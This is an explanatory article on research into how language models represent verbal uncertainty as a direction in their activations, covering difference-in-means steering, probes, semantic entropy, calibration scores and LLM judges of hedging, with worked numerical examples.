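# Verbal uncertainty as a direction in a language model's activations, and steering it to match internal uncertainty

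## Confident false answers and the tools for looking inside a model

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some of their statements are false, and researchers call these hallucinations. A false answer is often worded as confidently as a true one. Since 2025, several research groups have looked inside the models for the source of this confident wording and tried to adjust it, so that answers sound uncertain when the model's internal computation gives reason to doubt them.

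In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) use a question about England's 29th largest city as an example. A model can answer "Bournemouth" or "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth". Both answers name the same city, so they are either both right or both wrong. But a reader who cannot check the answer has little else besides its wording to go on, and flat wording invites that reader to rely on what may be a guess. If the same model were asked ten times and named six different cities, its semantic entropy, a measure of how much repeated answers differ in meaning, would be high, but readers couldn't tell that from the flat "Bournemouth". Ji and colleagues traced the doubt in a model's wording to one direction in its internal activations, which they named the verbal uncertainty feature. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of how these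 models store information.

### The residual stream

Today's chatbots mostly run on transformers, a type of network that turns each token into a list of numbers (a vector) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds its result back to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any one token position,

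vector after a layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output.

The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms what is already at the current position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The model's activations are the values these vectors take while it runs.

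Because layers only add to the vector, whatever an early layer adds stays available until a later one cancels it. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. No single entry is special. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore little reason to expect a single entry to represent doubt, so researchers look for a direction, meaning a fixed combination of all the entries.

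### Finding a direction by subtraction

A property has a linear direction if adding a fixed vector to the activations produces more of the property, and if an activation's position along that vector measures how much of the property is present. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute but not very informative, because a direction for sentiment in one model doesn't imply that another model has one for hedging. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset.

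The usual way to find a direction is to subtract one average activation from another. Suppose a model's residual stream has only two entries. Three questions that it answers without hedging give the activations (1, 4), (2, 2) and (3, 3), with mean (2, 3). Three that it answers with hedging give (4, 8), (5, 6) and (6, 7), with mean (5, 7). Subtracting the first mean from the second gives (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, (0.6, 0.8).

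An activation's position along this direction is the dot product of the two, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For (2, 2) that is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8. The three flat cases give 3.8, 2.8 and 4.2, and the three doubtful ones give 8.8, 7.8 and 9.2, so a cut at 6 separates the two sets. Most of the scatter within each set has averaged out, leaving the difference between the sets.

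Ji and colleagues did the same with real models. They selected the questions that drew the most and the least doubtful answers, recorded the activation at the last token of each question, took the difference between the two sets' means at each layer, and rescaled it to length one. A weakness of this method is that it picks up everything that differs between the two sets. If the questions with doubtful answers are also longer, or concern more obscure people, the direction will partly reflect length or obscurity. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) warn of this contamination in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*.

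### Comparing two directions

One way to check a direction is to extract it again from different questions and see whether it comes out the same. Cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, measures how closely the two directions match. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96.

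Whether a cosine counts as high depends on the number of dimensions, *d*. If the space is rotated so that one vector of length one lies along the first axis, its cosine with a second, randomly chosen vector of length one is the second vector's first entry. The squares of the second vector's *d* entries add up to 1, and the vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so each square averages 1/*d*. The first entry is as often negative as positive, so chance cosines average zero, with a typical size of about 1/√*d*. In two dimensions that is 0.71, so even a cosine this large doesn't suggest that two vectors are related. In 4,096 dimensions, an ordinary width for a mid-sized model, the typical size is 1/64, or about 0.016.

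A cosine of 0.3 between two directions in such a model is about nineteen times the typical chance value, even though the angle between them is about 73 degrees. A cosine near zero is weak evidence that a model has learned to separate two properties, since almost any two vectors would give the same result. Lee and colleagues describe how this observation weakened earlier claims that separable concepts have orthogonal directions.

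The 1/√*d* figure assumes that vectors are equally likely to point in any direction, but real ones are not. Elhage and colleagues found that the token embeddings of large models occupy a relatively small fraction of the available dimensions. If two vectors lie within the same 100 dimensions, their typical chance cosine is 0.1, so running shuffled or random data through the same model gives a safer baseline.

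### Steering

Once researchers have a direction *r*, they can add a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs:

*h* ← *h* + α*r*.

This operation, called steering, leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the number α sets its strength and sign. In the toy model, adding 5 × (0.6, 0.8) to the flat activation (2, 2) gives (5, 6), which is one of the doubtful activations. A negative α would push the other way. Because unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly orthogonal, a push of size 5 along one typically moves an activation by only about 0.08 along another.

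However, steering works better in some cases than others. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested it on six models and 38 multiple-choice datasets covering personas, truthfulness and safety. They measured how steeply the targeted answer's score rose relative to its rival's as the steering grew stronger. This slope correlated at 0.76 with a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared distance between the means of the two contrasting sets divided by the total variance within them. Steering therefore tended to work better when the sets were far apart and each was compact. This is only a correlation, and multiple-choice scores may not carry over to free-form text, but it is a reason to check how cleanly flat and doubtful questions separate before expecting much from a hedging direction.

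Ji and colleagues present hedging as similar to refusal, which earlier work had linked to a single direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that removing one difference-in-means direction from chat models' activations largely stopped them refusing harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Later, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of refusals and found them geometrically distinct, though steering along them led to much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much.

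### Probes, and why reading is weaker evidence than intervening

A probe is a small model trained to predict some property from activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method, which researchers first used widely to look for linguistic properties. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a learned weight, adds the results and, for a yes-or-no property, applies a cut-off. In the toy model, a linear probe with weights (0.6, 0.8) and a cut-off of 6 perfectly separates doubtful answers from the rest.

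A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Changing the activations can test whether it does. In the toy example, suppose the later layers use only the first entry to choose between flat and hedged wording, and hedge whenever it exceeds 3.5. A probe that reads only the second entry, with a threshold of 5, still classifies all six questions correctly. But adding 4 to the second entry changes none of the answers, while adding 3 to the first turns every flat answer into a hedged one.

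The same example shows a limit of steering. A push along (0.6, 0.8) would also produce hedging in this model because it raises the first entry, but the larger change, to the second entry, would do nothing. Successful steering is good evidence that something along the direction affects the behaviour, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, caution that it does not show that the direction is the only representation of the property, or a complete one.

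Researchers can also intervene through amnesic probing, in which they delete the component of the activation along the probe's direction and check whether the behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites the main finding of the original work on this method, that how accurately a probe reads a property need not correlate with how much the task depends on it. Barez and colleagues note that finding no change after the deletion is not conclusive either, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

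Failed probes need the same care, because a model may represent the information linearly but in different terms from the probe's labels. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99 percent when the researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours".

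Interventions also need controls, since disturbing a network in any direction may change its output. Ji and colleagues compared their steering method with random vectors of matched size on a set of questions drawn from web searches. Their method cut the rate of confident false answers from 40.2 to 26.2 percent, while the random vectors cut it to 35.2 percent. A fair measure of the direction's contribution is therefore the 9-point difference between the two results, rather than the full 14-point drop.

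### Scoring a confidence

Work on uncertainty also needs a way to evaluate a model's confidence. Confidence here is a number from 0 to 1 attached to each answer. The model is calibrated if 80 percent of the answers with confidence 0.8 are right, and likewise at every other level. Three scores are common in this literature.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and the fraction of right answers in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better for both. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing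 gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

Imagine three models that give the same ten answers, six of them right, and differ only in the confidence they attach.

| Model | Confidence on answers 1–5 (four right) | Confidence on answers 6–10 (two right) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

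Model A is overconfident by 0.1 on the first five answers and by 0.3 on the rest, so its ECE is 0.2. There are 24 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 17/24.

Model B attaches its average accuracy to every answer. All its answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so its ECE is exactly zero. A model with any level of accuracy can get a zero ECE this way, but its confidences are useless to the person asking about England's 29th largest city, who would see "60 percent" beside both Bournemouth and Paris as the capital of France. ECE gives B and C the same score, although C's confidences help a reader decide which answers to check. AUROC shows that B's confidences don't separate right answers from wrong ones, but it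 gives A and C the same score because it depends only on the order of the confidences and doesn't measure A's overconfidence. The Brier score penalizes both faults and correctly ranks C first. It also ranks B slightly ahead of A, so a better Brier score does not by itself mean that a model has become better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tested the constant-confidence trick on a real image classifier by replacing every confidence with the average measured on 10,000 held-out images. On a scale where 100 is the maximum error, ECE fell from 9.42 to 0.18, lower than with any of the three standard recalibration methods they compared it with. The Brier score worsened from 22.73 to 27.51, and accuracy stayed at 85.14 percent. Reporting only ECE and accuracy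 would have made the change look like a large improvement.

ECE can penalise a forecaster for reporting the true probabilities. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) considers events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who reports these probabilities exactly almost never gives the same number twice. If ECE groups only identical forecasts, each one is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1, and the error is at least one third. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 gets an error that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Binned versions of ECE can also favour the constant forecast. The average squared error, by contrast, is lowest in expectation for the forecaster who reports the true probabilities.

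## Internal uncertainty and how it is measured

A confidence score can come from an answer's wording, from the model's computation, or from the answers the model gives when asked the same question repeatedly. Internal uncertainty is how unsure the model is by the last two measures, regardless of the answer's wording. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they use proxies, which can give different results for the same question.

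### Four stand-ins

A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, so researchers can get a probability for each answer without extra computation. On a multiple-choice question, this is the probability of the chosen letter. Raw probabilities are often too high. If answers with probability 0.95 are right only 70 percent of the time on held-out questions, a researcher can map 0.95 to 0.70 and adjust other probabilities the same way. The result is called a calibrated log-probability because researchers usually work with the logarithms of probabilities. The mapping can lower the ECE, but it doesn't change the AUROC as long as it keeps the answers in the same order.

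Answer probability is harder to use as a measure of uncertainty when answers are long, because a sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so shrinks as the sentence grows. It also depends on phrasing. For example, a model that splits its probability between "Bournemouth" and "It's Bournemouth" looks unsure, although both answers name the same city. The relationship between answer probability and correctness may also change with the model's settings. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with and without written reasoning. High answer probability was associated with right answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on.

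Another option is to ask the model the same question ten times and count the right answers. The resulting accuracy is close to what a user wants to know, but computing it requires an answer key, so it can't be used on questions whose answers aren't already known. It is mainly used as a target for other methods. Miao and Ungar, for example, train a probe to predict it. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish between a model that repeats one false answer ten times, one that gives ten different false answers and one that refuses ten times, since all three score zero.

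Semantic entropy measures how widely the same repeated answers spread over different meanings. It needs no answer key, but it is slow. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) timed several methods on the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. Semantic entropy added at least 55.6 seconds per question, while scores based on token probabilities added less than a thousandth of a second.

Finally, a probe can learn to predict any of these quantities from the activations.

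| Measure | Extra answers per question | Needs an answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated log-probability | None | To fit the mapping |
| Accuracy over repeated samples | About ten | For every question |
| Semantic entropy | About ten, plus a model to group them | No |
| Probe | None after training | Only if it predicts accuracy or correctness |

### Semantic entropy on one question

Ji and colleagues sample ten answers at temperature 1. (Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens.) A second model then groups the answers, putting two together if each implies the other. If group *i* holds a share *p<sub>i</sub>* of the answers,

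semantic entropy = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* ln *p<sub>i</sub>*.

One of their examples asks when McDonald's sold 1 million burgers. The ten answers fell into five groups.

| Content of the answers | Number | Share *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to verify, or not aware of a date | 4 | 0.4 | 0.367 |
| 1954, 1955, or April 15, 1955 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| Needs to know which McDonald's | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
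| A fast-food chain that has long sold burgers | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| The brothers who founded the company | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 1.42 |

The entropy is highest, at ln 10 or 2.30, when all ten answers differ. Dividing 1.42 by 2.30 gives the question a score of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This figure depends heavily on the grouping. The refusals form their own group, so they count as a competing answer. The answers naming 1954 and 1955 share a group although they contradict each other. Separating them would raise the entropy to 1.61, or 0.70 on the same scale. Merging all seven answers that give no date would instead lower it to 0.61, or 0.27. Only three of the ten answers commit to a date, so most of the 1.42 reflects whether and how the model responds, rather than doubt between dates.

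### Where semantic entropy fails

Another question in the same set is what a third divided by a half equals. The correct answer is two thirds. In eight of ten samples, the model treated "a third" as the number 3, divided it by 0.5 and answered 6. The other two samples started correctly from 1/3 but broke off before reaching a result. All ten were grouped together, so the entropy was 0. Putting the two incomplete samples in their own group would give an entropy of 0.50, which is still low.

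When a model correctly names the capital of France ten times out of ten, its answers form one group of ten, just as they do when it gives the same wrong answer to another question ten times. Any score that depends only on agreement among the samples must be the same for both questions, whether it uses semantic entropy, a majority vote or a count of distinct answers. Such scores therefore can't flag an error that every sample repeats. Detecting one requires another source of information, such as the activations or another model.

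Consistent refusals also score 0. For example, when asked which TV creatures ate Blue String Pudding, the model said ten times that it did not know. Ji and colleagues treat the zero score as an artefact of using entropy as a proxy for uncertainty. Their Llama 3.1 model refused in every sample on 1.4 percent of questions in TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, but on 31.0 percent in PopQA, which asks about both famous and obscure people and things. These refusals express high verbal uncertainty but have low entropy, so they weaken any correlation between the two, even if the model is right to refuse.

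Semantic entropy can also be high when the answer is right. The horse Auroras Encore won the 2013 Grand National, and all the sampled answers that Ji and colleagues print name it. But those answers add different jockeys, finishing times and other details, and the entropy was 1.83. Ten equally weighted samples give that value only if they split into a group of three, a pair and five single answers. Their method sets the steering strength from semantic entropy, so it turned this right answer into a refusal.

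Another problem is that the samples may not resemble the answer a reader sees. One question was what chemists were trying to synthesise when they discovered the dye mauveine. All ten samples gave the correct answer, quinine, so the entropy was 0. But the researchers generated the answer they evaluated separately, at a temperature of 0.1, and it was incorrect ("Quinoline").

Some apparent errors of this kind are mistakes in marking. In one case, the model defined nuclear fission correctly ten times but was marked wrong because the reference answers were variants of the title "Split", including ones for an album and a song. Estimates of how often models are confidently wrong will include a few such cases.

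### How common high-certainty errors are

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a model's most likely answer a self-consistent error if it is wrong and fifteen sampled answers all mean the same thing as it. They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Disagreement among samples therefore detects a smaller share of the errors in larger models.

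Tan and colleagues then tested error detection on three of these models and one from Mistral. Semantic entropy separated inconsistent errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but on self-consistent errors its AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, which is about chance. Much of this drop follows from the definition, since Tan and colleagues selected these errors because the sampled answers agreed. The drop for token probability is more informative: its AUROC fell from between 0.65 and 0.86 to between 0.46 and 0.63. Probes trained to recognise wrong answers from activations still reached 0.75 to 0.86 on the same kind of data, so the activations contain some information about errors that is missing from the samples.

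The number of errors that count as self-consistent depends on the sampling settings. Suppose a single token determines the answer, and the model gives one option a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. At temperature 1, ten samples all agree about 11 percent of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to 0.94 and 0.06, so all ten samples agree about 55 percent of the time. Tan and colleagues sampled at 0.5, so the samples for some of their self-consistent errors might have disagreed at the higher temperature that Ji and colleagues used.

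Developers train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Post-training also appears to make confident errors more common. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on about 22,000 factual questions, counting wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. Base models gave such answers to 0.2–0.5 percent of the questions, and post-trained models to 2.5–9.3 percent. These confident errors made up 1 percent or less of the base models' wrong answers and 5 to 16 percent of the post-trained models'. When the researchers sampled ten more answers for each of the post-trained models' confident errors, 68.4 percent of the errors came back with the same false name.

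The exact size of this effect is uncertain because the paper gives both 1,768 and 924 confident errors for the same post-trained Qwen3 model. Either figure is at least ten times the corresponding count for the base model. Part of the increase comes from chat formatting. When three post-trained models received the same bare prompts as the base models, they made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors. Huang and colleagues also found that post-training lowered the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.78 to 0.51. Ji and colleagues got a higher AUROC with a post-trained Llama model, at least 0.65 on each of three datasets.

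With written reasoning, a model makes fewer errors, but its wrong answers agree more often, so disagreement among its samples is a weaker sign of error. Althoubi sampled eight answers to each problem from two Qwen3 models and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. For example, if five answers are wrong and three of them agree, 3 of the 10 possible pairs match, and the chance is 0.3. Switching reasoning on raised the average chance in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37 to 14 percent.

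Models make some of these errors even when they know the answer. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) picked questions that a model consistently answered correctly under direct prompts, then used other harmless prompts that led it to answer some of them incorrectly. Between 9 and 43 percent of the resulting errors came with high certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports about 20 percent for a Mistral model in one setting of a related experiment. These shares are higher than those of Huang and colleagues, but these experiments used prompts chosen to induce errors and different thresholds for certainty.

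A newer model shows the same weakness on another task. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on 456 synthetic questions that depended on a definition the model did not have. Disagreement across ten samples detected its errors with an AUROC of only 0.62, and 0.56 when the missing definition gave a common word a new meaning. The model chose from fixed options, so this is a narrower test than measuring semantic entropy on free-form answers.

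A second model can help detect some errors that sampling from the first model misses. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. When Tan and colleagues combined a probe on the answering model with one on a second model that read the same answer, the AUROC on self-consistent errors rose to 0.81–0.93. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that even among the 5 percent of answers that seemed most certain from one model's own samples, models disagreed more on wrong answers than on right ones. Such checks help find errors, but they are evidence about the answer rather than about the answering model's own uncertainty.

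### Predicting entropy from a single pass

In 2024 Kossen and colleagues introduced semantic entropy probes, which estimate semantic entropy without repeated sampling for each new question. To train one, a researcher samples several answers to each of many questions, computes the semantic entropy of each question's answers, and fits a linear probe to predict it from the model's activations. Training doesn't require an answer key, and the trained probe needs only one forward pass per question. Ji and colleagues read the activations at the question's last token, so they can predict the entropy before the model writes anything.

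*Semantic Entropy Neurons* (Han, Kossen and colleagues) found that a very small set of neurons predicts semantic entropy as well as the full activations do. Changing those neurons also changed the entropy of the model's answers, so the model appears to use the information in them.

This saving makes detection less reliable, even on familiar data. When Ji and colleagues used semantic entropy computed from samples to detect false answers, its AUROC was 0.79 on TriviaQA, 0.65 on a set of web-search questions and 0.71 on PopQA. Their version of Kossen and colleagues' probe reached 0.67, 0.54 and 0.70. The probe did almost as well on PopQA but was close to guessing on the web-search questions.

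Transfer to new data is a harder test, and the clearest results are for probes that predict correctness instead of entropy. Braun and colleagues trained linear probes on one benchmark and tested them unchanged on three others. Across three reasoning models, the average AUROC fell from 0.75–0.81 on the original benchmark to 0.62–0.66 on the others. More complex probes did no better overall. On Gemma 4, two of them scored exactly 0.50 on every other benchmark after training on TriviaQA. A simple difference-in-means direction between wrong and right answers scored lower on the original benchmark, at 0.70–0.77, but lost only 1 to 4 points on the others.

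Entropy probes might transfer better, since their target does not depend on which facts a model gets right. They would still miss the errors that semantic entropy misses. If a model always answers that a third divided by a half is 6, a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would give that wrong answer a score of zero.

### One quantity or several

Internal uncertainty may not be a single quantity, since its proxies seem to differ by more than noise. The failures of semantic entropy suggest this, as does the work of Simhi and colleagues, in which a model can give a false answer with high or low certainty whether or not it has the relevant knowledge. Uncertainty may also have different sources. For example, a good response would be to ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous and to look something up when a fact is missing.

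Braun and colleagues tried to detect such sources of uncertainty using separate directions in the model's activations. They began with published lists of 61 words that mark uncertainty, such as "ambiguous" and "unknown", and 348 that mark certainty, such as "doubtless". A sentence-comparison model sorted both lists into four categories: ambiguity, incompleteness (missing information), conflicting evidence and general uncertainty.

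For each word, they computed the direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to produce that word. To do this, they used a Jacobian, a matrix that describes how small changes to the vector at one layer alter the vector at the last layer. They averaged the Jacobian over ordinary text and traced each word's output score back through it. Within each category, they averaged the directions for the uncertain words, subtracted the average for the certain ones and rescaled the result to length one. They then made the four resulting directions perpendicular to one another. These directions span the U-Space, which can be built without an answer key or training.

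The directions are at right angles by design, but the model's own representations of the categories look less separate. In another test, Braun and colleagues wrote twelve pairs of prompts for each category, each with an uncertain and a clear version. One pair described a shipping charge whose handling fee was either unrecorded or 85 pounds. For each category, they subtracted the average activations for the clear prompts from those for the uncertain ones and looked for the words closest to the difference. Out of 248,320 vocabulary items, "ambiguous" ranked second for ambiguity and "controversial" ranked second for conflicting evidence, while random directions gave no meaningful words. So the model does represent the categories in recognisable terms, but the differences for ambiguity, incompleteness and conflicting evidence also share a large common part, with cosines of 0.51 to 0.65 between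 them.

To score an answer, the method reads the activation at the marker where the model's reasoning ends. It takes the activation's positions along the four directions and rescales them to a vector of length 2. It then replaces each entry *x* with ln(1 + *e<sup>x</sup>*), which is always positive, and uses the length of the new vector as a measure of doubt. This length is 2.63 for an activation that points equally along all four directions, 2.44 for one that points along ambiguity alone, and 0.63 for one that points equally away from all four. Because of the rescaling, weak and strong signals with the same proportions get the same value. Finally, the method multiplies this value by the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities during its reasoning.

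The researchers tested the score on three reasoning models with four benchmarks of 1,000 questions each. Wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning, and length alone had an average AUROC of 0.69. So they also compared answers of similar length, which lowered the AUROC of length alone to 0.52.

| AUROC among answers of similar length | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5 | Magistral 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.658 | 0.686 | 0.635 |
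| Average next-token entropy | 0.661 | 0.689 | 0.626 |
| Four directions alone | 0.663 | 0.667 | 0.676 |
| Directions combined with next-token entropy | 0.684 | 0.710 | 0.683 |

The combined score beats both of its parts on every model, which suggests that the directions and the token probabilities carry partly different information. But the gains are modest, and even at its best the combined score ranks a right and a wrong answer in the wrong order about 29 percent of the time. Semantic entropy performs almost the same as average next-token entropy, which needs no extra samples. This is consistent with the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), which questions whether any advanced method reliably beats a simple entropy score computed from token probabilities. Semantic entropy has a clearer advantage on short factual answers, at least for errors that vary between samples.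 Tan and colleagues found that it beat token probability in this setting on all four models in their detection test.

These accuracy figures combine the four categories, so they don't test whether the categories are distinct. Steering tests this more directly. Braun and colleagues added one direction at a time to Qwen3.5's activations in the middle and later layers while the model read a question, each scaled to between 3 and 17 percent of the activation's length. This could make the model hesitate and lose confidence even on simple questions. In another experiment, they added the ambiguity direction for 50 tokens in the middle of the model's reasoning, and the model lost confidence in that passage. The directions therefore affect what the model writes. But the evidence is individual answers from one model, without rates over a dataset, so it's unclear how reliably each direction produces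 its own kind of doubt.

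## Verbal uncertainty: hedges, refusals and stated numbers

Ji and colleagues define verbal uncertainty (VU) by the doubt a listener would take from an answer's wording:

VU(*U* | *C*) = 1 − Pr(*P* | *U*, *C*).

*P* is a proposition, such as that Bournemouth is England's 29th largest city. *U* is the utterance, here the model's answer, and *C* is the context, here the question. Pr is the probability that a listener assigns to *P* after hearing the answer. If the answer "Bournemouth" leaves a listener 90 percent sure of *P*, its VU is 0.1. If "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" leaves the same listener 50 percent sure, its VU is 0.5.

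The probability is the one the listener assigns, so the same words can convey different amounts of doubt to different people. Someone who distrusts chatbots may think an unhedged answer is only 60 percent likely to be true, and a geographer who knows the ranking will ignore the wording. In a survey by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider, the middle half of respondents took "we believe" to mean a probability between 65 and 85 percent. Context matters too, since the word "Bournemouth" on its own asserts something only in reply to a question.

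The definition works only if *P* is what the answer asserts. A listener who hears "It certainly isn't Bournemouth" will think Bournemouth has almost no chance of being right, so the VU for the proposition "It is Bournemouth" would be close to 1, even though the speaker sounds sure. Refusals are even harder to score, because they assert no answer.

### A second model as judge

Ji and colleagues have another model, Llama 3.1 70B, rate each answer's decisiveness from 0 to 1. Verbal uncertainty is one minus this score. The judge's prompt sets the scale with four example answers to a question about which episode of the television series *Criminal Minds* has a character become a profiler.

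| Wording of the example answer | Decisiveness | VU |
|---|---|---|
| "I think", then one episode | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| "I'm not really sure", "I think" and "may be", then one episode | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| "In either the first or second episode" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "I don't know which episode you're referring to" | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The answer that offers two episodes has no hedging phrases, but it scores as more doubtful than the answer with three of them. This fits the definition, since a listener can give each episode only about a 50 percent chance of being correct. However, the prompt is about how certain the answering model seems, which is not quite the same as how likely a listener would find the claim.

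A question's VU is averaged over several sampled answers, so five unhedged answers and five refusals give about the same VU as ten answers that each offer two possible episodes. The prompt also tells the model to hedge if it is unsure, so the scores reflect its wording under that instruction rather than its everyday wording.

### Does the judge agree with people?

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) introduced the method in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, using Google's Gemini Ultra as the judge. They rewrote 100 answers to include phrases such as "highly likely" and found that the judge's scores generally agreed with Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey.

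In a larger check, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025, *MetaFaith*) found that the 2024 set-up's scores for 300 rewritten answers correlated at only 0.21 with human ratings. A revised prompt with Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge reached 0.67, and 0.68 on 800 other texts that people had rated. The low figure matters here because Ji and colleagues' prompt reuses the 2024 prompt's four example answers and much of its wording, though with a different judge. The published version of their paper adds a human evaluation of its scores.

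In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) compared eight judges on the same 800 texts. Gemini 2.0 Flash again scored highest, at 0.68, while GPT-5 scored only 0.55, so a newer judge is not necessarily better.

Averages over many sentences are much closer to human judgement. Liu and Cohan scored 110 sentences for each of 16 phrases. The mean for "likely" was 0.71, compared with a survey median of 0.70, and the largest gap for any phrase was 0.08. The scores are therefore more reliable for comparing large sets of answers than for judging a single answer. "Almost no chance" scored 0.03, close to the score for a refusal, even though someone who uses the phrase is quite sure the event won't happen.

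Ji and colleagues also tried two other judges, Mixtral 8x7B and Qwen2.5 72B, and a method that needs no judge. It converts each answer into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and measures its similarity to stock phrases such as "My answer might not be entirely accurate, but..." and "Not a clue". The directions extracted using each set of scores, called verbal uncertainty features (VUFs), were closely aligned in the middle and later layers of Llama 3.1. However, each direction depends only on questions at the two ends of the scale, so this doesn't show that the methods give similar scores to the hedged answers in between.

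### Hedging, refusing and giving a number

A model can express doubt by hedging its answer, refusing to answer, or giving a number when asked how sure it is. These three may not match, though researchers often treat them as interchangeable.

An example from Ji and colleagues shows the difference between hedging and refusing. Llama 3.1 correctly named the Harlem River, without hedging, when asked which river bounds Manhattan besides the Hudson and the East. With moderate steering along the VUF, it wrote that it was not certain but still named the Harlem. When the researchers doubled the strength, it answered that it could not verify the name. The hedged answer is more useful than the refusal because it still gives the reader a correct name to check.

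Hedges and stated numbers can also disagree. Asked for Australia's capital, a model might answer "I think it's Canberra" and then say it is 99 percent sure, because "I think" was only a polite habit. It might answer a different question with an unhedged "Bournemouth" and then say it is 30 percent sure. The number usually comes from a separate request, so it need not match the earlier wording. Yona and colleagues prefer hedges partly because words can also convey why the speaker is unsure. A number inside the answer, as in "there's a 30 percent chance it's Bournemouth", works like a hedge, because the listener learns of the doubt from the answer itself.

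A model can refuse to answer and still state high confidence. For safety reasons, it might refuse to explain how to pick a lock but still give a 95 percent probability that its explanation would be correct.

Ji and colleagues' judge gives every refusal a decisiveness of 0, which puts "I think it's Bournemouth" and "I don't know" on one scale. The prompt used by Yona and colleagues gave refusals 1.0, but this did not affect their results because they excluded refusals, reasoning that an answer with no claim has no decisiveness to measure. Scoring refusals as 0 is reasonable for factual questions, since "I don't know" gives a listener no reason to believe any particular answer. But this scoring rule also assumes that refusing is a stronger form of hedging within the model.

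The assumption affects the direction. Ji and colleagues note that their models rarely hedged without refusing in ordinary output. For their steering experiments, they extracted the direction from questions with a VU of at most 0.05 or at least 0.9. The hedges in the judge's examples all fall between those two ranges. If a question's answers mix refusals with a VU of 1 and hedges with a VU of 0.5, at least 80 percent must be refusals for the average to reach 0.9.

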